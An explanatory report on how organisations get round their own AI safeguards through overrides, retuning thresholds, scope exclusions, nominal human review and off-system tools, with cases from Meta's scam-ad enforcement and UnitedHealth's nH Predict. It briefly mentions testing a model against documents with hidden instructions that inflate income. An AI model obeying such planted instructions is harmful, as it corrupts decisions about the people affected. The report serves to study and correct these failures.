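# How organisations bypass their own AI safeguards: workflows, incentives and remedies

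## What technical safeguards do and how organisations get round them

Banks, insurers, employers and technology companies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, which claims to pay, whom to interview and when a product is ready for release. They also use technical safeguards, which are tests, limits, filters or required checks meant to stop an AI system, or a decision based on it, from causing harm. Some safeguards fail because of design errors. Others work as designed but don't change the decision, because of how the organisation makes it. Any practice that makes a safeguard ineffective in this way is a bypass, whether or not it breaks a rule or is intentional. For example, a sales director bypasses a safeguard by releasing a product that failed its tests, and a reviewer with ninety seconds per file does so by confirming whatever the screen shows.

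Five safeguards are especially common: pre-release evaluation, access restrictions, model validation, bias testing and human review. The following example uses an imaginary bank and invented figures to show when each one acts.

### A loan application and the safeguards it meets

The owner of a small bakery asks a bank for $20,000. Her application passes through five steps:

1. Data entry: she uploads her bank statements, and a language model copies her income and debts into a form.
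2. Score: a statistical model turns the form into an estimate of the chance that she will default, in her case 10%.
3. Threshold: the bank's software compares the estimate with a limit of 8% and, because hers is higher, marks the application for refusal.
4. Human check: a loan officer reads the file and either confirms the refusal or reverses it.
5. Decision: the bank writes to her with its answer.

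Pre-release evaluation means testing a finished system before its developer puts it into use. The team behind the language model might run it on thousands of old statements, count the figures it misreads, and try documents that contain hidden instructions to inflate the applicant's income. Such tests can reveal faults while they are still easy to fix. They cannot reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and they protect no one if the company launches the system despite a bad result.

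At data entry, access restrictions determine who can open the baker's file and which tools can process it. The bank might give the lending team access, keep the marketing department out, and block public chatbots on its network. These controls stop people who lack permission, but do little to prevent authorised staff from misusing the file or photographing the screen with a private phone.

Model validation is the safeguard for the score. People independent of a model's developers and users test whether the model is fit for its purpose. For American banks the main reference is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. It divides validation into three parts. Validators first examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They then compare its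 estimates with what happened, checking, for example, whether about one in ten of the borrowers who scored 10% defaulted. Finally, the bank keeps monitoring the model as markets and customers change. These checks can expose a model that learned from boom years and underestimates defaults in a recession, but they cannot ensure that the bank uses the model properly. The regulators warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, for instance by using a personal-loan model to assess a bakery.

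Bias testing fits most naturally at the threshold, where scores turn into a provisional yes or no. A common measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 60% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. The bank can use the ratio to find a gap that nobody would notice in single files, but not to explain the gap or to determine whether it treated this baker fairly.

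The law also affects how much a poor ratio matters to the bank. Until this year, the US regulation on credit discrimination contained an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group more than others. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026 and declared that the underlying statute does not recognise this kind of liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change in October. Unless they win, a lender that finds a poor ratio has less legal reason to act on it.

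Human review comes last. The loan officer can notice things the model has no data on, such as a two-month closure for building work that explains the baker's poor income last year. The main weakness of human review is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence should lead them to reject it. The reviewer's position is awkward from the start. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is working.

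According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and to disregard, reverse or halt what the system does. Awareness may not be enough, because an officer who knows about automation bias still has only ninety seconds per file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, deals inadequately with two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it.

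### False positives and false negatives

Every safeguard that sorts cases flags some harmless ones (false positives) and lets some harmful ones through (false negatives). For the bank's limit, a false positive is an applicant marked for refusal who would have repaid, and a false negative is one who passes and then defaults.

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications and considers raising its limit from 8% to 12%. Before any human check, the results might look like this:

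| | Limit of 8% | Limit of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for refusal | 200 | 100 |
| of these, would have repaid (false positives) | 150 | 60 |
| Passed | 800 | 900 |
| of these, will default (false negatives) | 30 | 40 |

The higher limit lets through 100 more applicants, including the baker. Ninety will repay and ten will not. The bank gains from the change if a default costs it less than nine times what it earns on a repaid loan, and loses if a default costs more. With the same model, the bank can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. The people who choose the limit are judging which error is worse and who should bear it, and they may have sales goals to meet.

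Defaults are also easier for the bank to see than wrongful refusals, because they show up in its accounts, while applicants it wrongly refused never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

### Five kinds of bypass

The baker's application can escape the bank's safeguards in five ways, and in each of them the technology may work perfectly.

Suppose the officer confirms the refusal, but the branch manager, who is two loans short of a quarterly goal, approves the application anyway. This is an override, in which someone with authority sets aside a safeguard's result. It is different when the officer reverses the software's recommendation because of the building work, since the bank's procedure gives the officer that choice and human review exists so that the officer can make it.

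The head of lending could get the same approval without touching the file, by raising the limit to 12%. The baker's 10% would then not trigger the safeguard, so no officer would look at her application. This is retuning, a change to a threshold, limit or model so that the safeguard triggers less often. It is harder to spot than an override because it leaves no trace in individual files, only a new number in a settings page. Retuning can also be ordinary maintenance, since 12% may be the better limit if the bank has good evidence on what defaults cost. The warning sign is a limit raised because of a sales shortfall, without new evidence about risk.

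Exclusion from scope happens earlier still, when someone classifies a system or decision so that the safeguard does not apply to it. Suppose the bank requires validation for every "model" but lists the language model that reads bank statements as a document tool. The tool could then misread the baker's income by a factor of ten without ever having been examined by a validator. Official definitions make this kind of exclusion possible. The American guidance defines "model" to exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based software, and the Federal Reserve and its partners also place generative and agentic AI out of scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that banks should still work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. A bank in a hurry can rely on the exclusion and ignore this advice, and the guidance is not enforceable in any case.

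In a nominal review, the required human check takes place but is unlikely to change the result. The officer has a long queue, the screen defaults to "confirm", and only reversals require a written explanation. The record will still show that a human reviewed the baker's file.

The law can make such a record valuable. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and special restrictions and safeguards apply to significant decisions of that kind. An organisation that can point to human involvement avoids them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to the EU's version of these rules.

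The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has tried to define meaningful human involvement. Its draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before the decision takes effect. Typing in the data does not qualify, and neither do occasional spot checks, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. These tests are sensible, but most of them concern what the reviewer is able to do, and a reviewer with full authority may still have no time to use it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

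The fifth kind is off-system use, in which staff move work to tools or channels that the safeguard does not cover. The officer, now badly behind, pastes the baker's statements into a personal chatbot account and asks whether she looks like a good risk. The bank has never validated that chatbot for lending or tested it for bias, and the bank's access restrictions no longer protect the baker's data. The officer then records the chatbot's answer in the official file as their own judgement.

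### Defects and attacks

In a bypass, the safeguard could have affected the case, but the organisation's own people or procedures led the decision round it. A safeguard can also fail without being bypassed, through a technical defect, such as a programming error that makes the software skip the 8% comparison whenever a field is blank, or through an outside attack, such as a fraudster forging bank statements to obtain a low score.

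These problems need different remedies. Engineers can repair the blank-field error and build better forgery detection, but a more accurate score won't stop a manager from ignoring it. A technical defect can also become a bypass, for example if the lending unit learns of the blank-field error and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce approvals.

### Work as written and work as done

The bank's manual need not mention any of the five practices. It might say only that an officer reviews every flagged application and records the reasons. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have terms for this gap between the manual and the practice. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, contrast people's ideas of how work should happen with the direct experience of those who do it. *Types of Work, an Explainer* adds "work-as-prescribed"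 for the version in rules and procedures. Here, the plainer term "work as written" refers to the manual, and "work as done" refers to the practice.

Differences between written procedure and actual practice are not always misconduct, and Hollnagel and Clay-Williams define their terms for the two so that neither has to be the right one. Loan officers may ignore a warning because they are lazy, or because they have learned that it appears whenever a customer has recently moved house. Several theories of organisational failure address how such gaps form and grow. Whatever the cause, somebody who checks only the bank's manual will wrongly conclude that its safeguards are working as intended.

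### The three lines

Large organisations usually divide risk control among three groups, known as the "three lines". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the standard description, and its *Statements of Position* (2026) page carries a version from July. The first line is management and the business units, which own the risks and run the controls. The second is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the other arrangements work. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, notes that reporting to the board helps auditors raise problems without undue influence.

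In the imaginary bank, the lending unit is the first line. It operates the limit, employs the loan officer and has the sales goal. The validators and compliance staff are the second line. The auditors check whether validation and review are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, but they would not normally revalidate the model themselves.

The lines are less clearly separated in real organisations. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, Marks complains that the new definition of the second line is so broad that it could include information security, finance and even production supervisors, and doubts that the model changes any decision. That vagueness is a problem for preventing bypasses, because if the security team both runs and monitors the access restrictions, it is partly checking its own work.

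The July wording also gives the second line only a "challenge" role, so a launch can go ahead over a validator's objections. The American bank regulators go further, saying that challengers should have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Even that does not give them stop authority, the power to halt a launch, sale or decision without the consent of the unit that gains from it.

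### When a bypass is justified

Some bypasses are reasonable. A safeguard can be wrong, as the bank's limit is for 150 of the 200 applicants it flags. It can also be applied to the wrong cases. A limit designed for unsecured loans, for example, makes little sense for a borrower who offers a building as security. And a safeguard can be too slow. If interest rates jump and the old model becomes useless overnight, the bank may do less harm by using a new model its validators have only partly examined than by keeping the old one they fully approved.

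The American regulators accept this last case. They write that validation generally comes before first use, but that "an urgent business need" may require a bank to start earlier. They then expect the bank to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, to tell the affected people who need to know, inside and outside the lending unit, and to consider compensating controls such as capping the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Most sales teams can describe most deadlines as urgent, so these conditions are more useful than the phrase itself. If a bank records who approved the early start, limits the number of loans and sets a date for finishing the validation, somebody can check the exception later.

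## Advertising sales: Meta's limits on blocking suspected fraud

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, scores advertisers for fraud much as the imaginary bank scores borrowers for default, and blocks those whose scores are too high. Almost all of Meta's revenue, which was $164.5 billion in 2024, comes from advertising, so it loses a customer whenever it blocks an advertiser.

Most of what outsiders know about this system comes from internal documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes republished their stories after giving them an award. The documents span about four years and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says they give a selective and distorted view of its work against fraud. In the replies that Reuters printed, he disputes what several documents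 mean but does not dispute that they are genuine.

In late 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. A broader estimate, which also covered illegal gambling and banned goods, came to 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Stone called the broader estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads 'might' have accounted for* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a Meta manager, later told a London conference that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024. That is $5 billion to $7 billion, well below the $16 billion estimate but close to the staff's $7 billion estimate for higher-risk ads.

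### How the fraud score works

In most countries, a fraudster who wants to advertise a fake investment scheme on Meta can open an account with little more than an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. The fraudster then competes with other advertisers in an automated auction for space in users' feeds.

Before an ad auction, Meta's systems estimate the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. If it is at least 95%, Meta bans the advertiser. If it is lower but fraud still seems likely, the advertiser can stay but must pay more to win the auction, which Meta calls a "penalty bid". If the advertiser still wins, Meta shows the ad to people who seem likely to be interested. Anyone who clicks on it will probably see more scams, because the personalisation system treats the click as a sign of interest.

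Penalty bids are meant to make fraud less profitable and so less common. Their effect on Meta's income depends on how much suspected fraudsters cut back on ads. For example, a hypothetical advertiser might spend $100,000 a month before a penalty raises its prices by 50%. It would then pay Meta $90,000 if it bought 40% fewer ads, but $120,000, more than before the penalty, if it bought only 20% fewer. Stone says tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall, which suggests the penalties reduced fraud at some cost to Meta. But Meta still takes money from advertisers it believes are probably criminals, and honest businesses that the system wrongly suspects also pay the surcharge.

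Meta used the penalty on customers including Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among its 200 largest advertisers worldwide. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, so it charged the company more. Meta says it later cut ties but does not say when. Reuters went to the company's listed address, on a residential street in a mountain town, and found that the address did not exist.

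Meta also allows some large advertisers more strikes than small ones. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser could receive at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. This higher allowance protects the accounts that can do the most damage. Part of the gap may be defensible, because an equally honest account that runs sixty times as many ads will attract about sixty times as many mistaken flags. But Meta could correct for that by judging all advertisers on the share of their ads that break the rules.

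Some scams never reach the threshold because Meta's rules don't cover them. Singapore's police once sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in Singapore. Meta staff found that only 23% violated its policies, while the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The examples included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies. This report calls the problem exclusion from scope, and a more accurate model would not fix it.

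### What a 95% threshold implies

A little arithmetic shows how demanding 95% is. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud. If Meta leaves the account open, the expected harm is *p* times the cost of a missed fraud. If Meta blocks it, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a wrongful block. Blocking is therefore right when

*p* × (cost of a missed fraud) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrongful block).

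At the threshold the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives the ratio of the two costs:

(cost of a wrongful block) ÷ (cost of a missed fraud) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

For a threshold of 95%, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. A company that follows this rule and waits for 95% certainty is treating one wrongful block as 19 times as costly as one missed fraud. Other thresholds imply other ratios:

| Certainty needed for a ban | Cost of a wrongful block, relative to a missed fraud |
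|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

This is an illustration. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone at Meta chose 95% by weighing the two costs this way.

If 100 advertisers each score 90% and the scores are accurate, 90 are frauds and ten are honest, but Meta bans none of them. A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers through Instagram. An honest advertiser might also have stayed for years, whereas Meta may catch a fraudster the following week. But fraud can cause enormous losses. In March 2025, US prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million in proceeds from a single stock scam that used Facebook and Instagram ads. Meta's threshold makes sense only if a wrongful block is on average 19 times as bad as leaving a fraud running, and it is hard to see why it would be.

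The formula assumes Meta can only block an advertiser or do nothing, but Meta can also impose a penalty bid. If penalties prevent some of the harm, a missed fraud does less harm and a higher threshold for bans makes more sense. The right threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Users bear most of the loss from a missed fraud, while Meta loses revenue whenever it blocks a paying advertiser, rightly or wrongly. A company that considered only its own finances would therefore want a high threshold, even if a low one were better for the public.

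A high threshold isn't a bypass in itself. Raising the threshold to ban fewer advertisers would be retuning, but the documents described by Reuters contain no evidence that Meta did this.

### A cap on lost revenue

There is better evidence that revenue limited enforcement. According to a February 2025 document, in the first half of that year the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. Meta's revenue in those six months was $90 billion, so the cap was about $135 million. The manager in charge urged the team to be cautious and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The cap covered lost revenue from both scams and harmless ads blocked by mistake.

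Staff had estimated in November 2024 that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to come from a well-known brand or public figure. Even if the team had made no mistakes, it could have removed only about 4% of this revenue before reaching its cap.

A cap of this kind can also raise the fraud score needed for a ban above the written threshold. Suppose the team bans advertisers in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and those above 97% bring in $135 million. The allowance then runs out at 97%, and everyone below that score stays, whatever the written threshold is. If fraudsters spent twice as much the following year, the allowance would run out at a higher score, and the team would need even stronger evidence to ban an advertiser.

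Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's reported removal of four fraudulent campaigns in 2025 may support him. They had brought in a combined $67 million a month, and losing that income for two months would have used up almost the whole allowance, so either the team counted its losses differently or the limit was flexible. But the manager's message reads as if staff were expected to stay under a number, and even a soft limit can discourage them from proposing expensive bans.

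The cap was part of a broader plan to reduce fraud gradually. In October 2024, executives presented the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with what they called a moderate approach, focused on countries where they feared regulators would soon act. They then set goals to lower the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Staff worried that an abrupt drop would upset the company's business projections. They also expected fines of up to $1 billion, but according to one document, six months of revenue from the legally riskiest scams would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denies that this is company policy.

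Stone cites a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months as evidence of progress. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much to celebrate this, given how Meta had treated users' reports. In 2023, safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week, and people who get no answer may stop reporting. Those reports were about fraudsters messaging users, not about ads, so they don't show that the 58% figure is wrong. But user reports are only an indirect measure of how many scam ads people see.

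### The China team

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers comes closest to a test of what stronger enforcement could achieve. China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's ad sales to these companies reached $18.4 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It created a team to deal with the problem, and the share fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024.

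The work stopped after a request to "pause", which a document from late 2024 attributes to a change in integrity strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Meta's revenue from China. At 2024 sales levels, the difference between 9% and 16% is worth about $1.3 billion a year.

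Stone says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), he adds that the teams doubled their goal for reducing fraud. A global programme could sensibly replace a local one, but in February 2025 managers wrote that they would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world, and would only keep China's share of global harm steady. Stone attributes that decision to a focus on the highest-risk harms.

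The figures show that Meta had tools that could halve the problem within months, so it is hard to blame the return to 16% on a technical limit. They don't isolate the team's effect, because Meta admitted new agencies around the time it disbanded the team, and fraud was growing across the internet.

Chinese agencies also had a way round the automated filter. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which pass accounts on to smaller ones. When the filter flagged an ordinary advertiser's ad, Meta often took it down at once. When it flagged an ad from one of these agencies, the ad kept running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta called the arrangement "mistake prevention", and it probably did keep some honest ads from being removed. But staff noted that waiting for human review gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

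Horwitz tested this by renting accounts through smaller agencies, telling them he planned to break the rules, and running ads that promised a return of 10% a week. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool offered to improve them with lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems had shut down his flagged ads immediately. This was one reporter's small trial, but it suggests that whether an ad came through an agency could matter more than its content.

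In May 2025, staff examined 800 Chinese accounts that had generated $28 million in rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a small group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth would not object. Stone says the figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts. Even so, the exchange shows that the safety team had detected the rule-breaking ads but lacked the authority to stop them without the sales side's permission.

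Rob Leathern, who oversaw advertiser checks at Facebook until 2020, suggested a simple alternative to Lazarus. Meta could measure the share of bad ads from each agency and drop the agencies that stayed above a limit.

### Identity checks and displaced fraud

Meta could also make it harder for banned advertisers to return under a new name by verifying every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. They also estimated that Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks. Leaders chose what the documents call a "reactive only" approach, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers require it. Stone denies that Meta tried to stall regulation and says verification works best alongside other tools.

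Taiwan required verification, and its regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profit in Taiwan. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports larger declines, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but its figures include the effects of several measures over a longer period.

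When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser's ads in one country, its systems showed them more often in any other countries the advertiser had chosen. The company recovered much of the lost revenue, and staff recognised that some of the harm had moved to those countries. A fall in fraud in one country therefore overstates the worldwide benefit.

Regulators may also have had a misleading picture of scam advertising on Meta's platforms. Japanese officials were searching Meta's public ad database for scams. Meta staff identified the most common search terms, repeated the searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone says this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the database. The removals did protect some users, but they also made the database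 a poor sample, because Meta had first removed the fraudulent ads that officials were most likely to look for.

### Verification, lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Meta has since moved towards broader identity checks. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. Amin had put the share at 55% for 2024. The remaining 10% is to come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. Meta also reported removing more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. These figures don't show how many scam ads still got through, or whether the 95% threshold and the revenue cap remain in place.

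Public authorities have used the internal documents in lawsuits against Meta. Santa Clara County in California sued in May, alleging that Meta charged more for some flagged ads and limited enforcement when it threatened profits, according to the Miami Herald's *California county sues Meta, alleging it made billions from scam ads*. Rhode Island followed on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that the state objects to the higher prices for suspected fraudsters and wants Meta to return its profits from the ads and accept a court-appointed monitor. These claims are allegations and rely partly on the same Reuters stories, so they don't independently confirm that reporting.

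Private plaintiffs have had little success so far. In June a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Another judge threw out a case about fraudulent property ads (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Meta has also invoked Section 230, the US law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America, which sued in April, argues that the law does not give Meta such sweeping immunity (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). How courts rule on that immunity will affect how much a missed fraud can cost Meta.

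The strongest regulatory action came on 3 December, when the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission suggested advertiser verification, easier reporting, and better training and resources for human reviewers, but did not mention ban thresholds or limits on lost revenue.

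Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. Meta's 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be over $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in penalties Meta's staff had expected.

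## Insurance claims: human review of an algorithm's predictions at UnitedHealth

Meta's safety staff needed near-certainty to act on a fraud score, but staff at UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, say they needed strong reasons to depart from an algorithm's prediction. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long older patients will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The safeguard is human review. UnitedHealth says only doctors can decide to stop paying for a stay, and that they apply Medicare's rules, not the prediction.

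The patients have Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains when members use less care, although it must cover whatever traditional Medicare would. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907. Shorter stays are not always worse for patients. Nursing facilities have a long history of keeping people longer than necessary, and the Subcommittee cites studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less of this care and did as well or better.

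### How nH Predict estimates a stay

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in May 2020, makes nH Predict and manages care after hospital for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers, including Humana. Most of what outsiders know about its use comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed current and former employees. They describe a process with five steps:

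1. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet.
2. The software looks for similar patients in a database of 6 million.
3. It estimates the hours of therapy the patient will need, the length of stay and a discharge date.
4. The case manager follows the patient's progress, then either asks for more time or recommends that payment stop.
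5. A naviHealth doctor makes the final decision, which the patient can appeal.

For one man in his eighties, who had a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the estimate was 17 days.

That number is based on how long similar people stayed, which is not the same as how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that people also leave because they have run out of money or have poor insurance. Validators could confirm that patients like this man usually left around day 17 and still not know whether those patients were well enough to leave. NaviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If insurers cut some of those stays short, the algorithm may have learned from earlier denials. NaviHealth has not published a study of the tool's accuracy.

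An average is also a poor deadline for an individual patient. If three similar patients need 9, 15 and 27 days of care, the average is 17. A cut-off on that day would leave the third patient ten days short, and human review is meant to identify such patients.

In at least one case, a reviewer appears to have relied on nH Predict's estimate. In 2019 the algorithm estimated that an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder would be ready for discharge in 16.6 days. A naviHealth doctor cited the estimate when judging that she no longer qualified for coverage, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative". Security Health Plan was a naviHealth client, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the case is evidence about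 the tool's use but not about UnitedHealth's management.

### The 1% target

Under UnitedHealth, naviHealth set case managers a target for how closely patients' stays should match the predictions. According to documents obtained by Ross and Herman, the target allowed stays to exceed the predicted days by less than 3% in 2022 and less than 1% in 2023. For a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours.

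However, NaviHealth applied the target to patients' combined days rather than to each patient separately, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay a total of 101 days. One case manager had 27 patients. If each were predicted to stay 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the allowance about 4.6 extra days. A single patient could use all of it if the other 26 left when predicted.

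The 2023 target counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient who went back to hospital on day 3 of a predicted 17 would free 14 days for other patients, so a failed recovery could help a case manager meet the target. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the change from 3% to 1% was less severe than it looks.

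A 1% allowance is very tight for one case manager's caseload, even when it applies to the average. Suppose the predictions are right on average and patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented but modest figure). The average for 27 patients would then vary by 8 ÷ √27, or about 1.5 days, which is nine times the 1% allowance. A case manager who got every decision right would miss the target nearly half the time by chance.

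A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target used company-wide data, where this kind of luck would mostly cancel out. The spokesperson also said that the target was one of several measures and that missing it only prompted a closer look. But the 1% target appeared in a document listing an individual case manager's goals, and a presentation tracked a group of employees against it each month. Former case managers say that supervisors focused on it. One of them, Amber Lynch, says naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

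### What reached the doctors

UnitedHealth's position and the former employees' accounts can be reconciled, because a doctor can make every denial while the prediction determines when the case comes up and what the case manager recommends. Under the target, asking for more time counted against the case manager if the doctor agreed, but recommending a denial did not. Some case managers told Ross and Herman that they hesitated to ask, and that doctors refused most of the requests they did make.

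The workload made careful preparation harder. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A training document gave case managers replies to use when nursing homes objected to a discharge. If a nurse argued that it was unsafe for a patient to leave, the case manager could point to the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth says the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. That purpose is reasonable, but asking the question this way makes the prediction the default and leaves the nursing home to disprove it.

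Some doctors also appear not to have used the information they received. In 2021, staff complained that doctors had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read the whole file.

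If these accounts are typical, the human review was nominal, but the evidence for this is much stronger for case managers than for doctors. The published documents show a length-of-stay target for the case managers who prepared the files, but none for the doctors who signed the denials. They also don't show how often doctors disagreed with a case manager's recommendation to stop paying. Planting files with known correct answers among the doctors' cases would provide better evidence about their reviews than either side's descriptions of their training.

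Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what a patient would need, but objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline. Since January 2024, federal rules have required insurers to base decisions on the individual's circumstances. The Medicare agency says an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but cannot end payment on the prediction alone.

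### The committee approvals of 2021

The Senate report concerns a different decision, whether to admit a patient to a facility at all. Insurers usually require prior authorization for this, meaning the hospital must get their approval first. The Subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS.

In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee heard about an "auto authorization model" for such requests. The model approved some automatically and sent the rest to staff. It took into account how often UnitedHealthcare denied the service and how much an automatic approval would save in labour costs. According to minutes from April, early tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher denial rate. The committee tentatively approved the model in May and agreed to reconsider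 later whether staff should review more cases.

The company's explanation for the extra denials, also in the minutes, was that reviewers had found "contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". This could be true, since a tool that helps people read files more thoroughly should turn up some overlooked reasons to refuse. But it should also turn up overlooked reasons to approve, and the minutes quoted by the Subcommittee record no check for those. Without one, it is hard to know whether the reviews became more accurate or just stricter.

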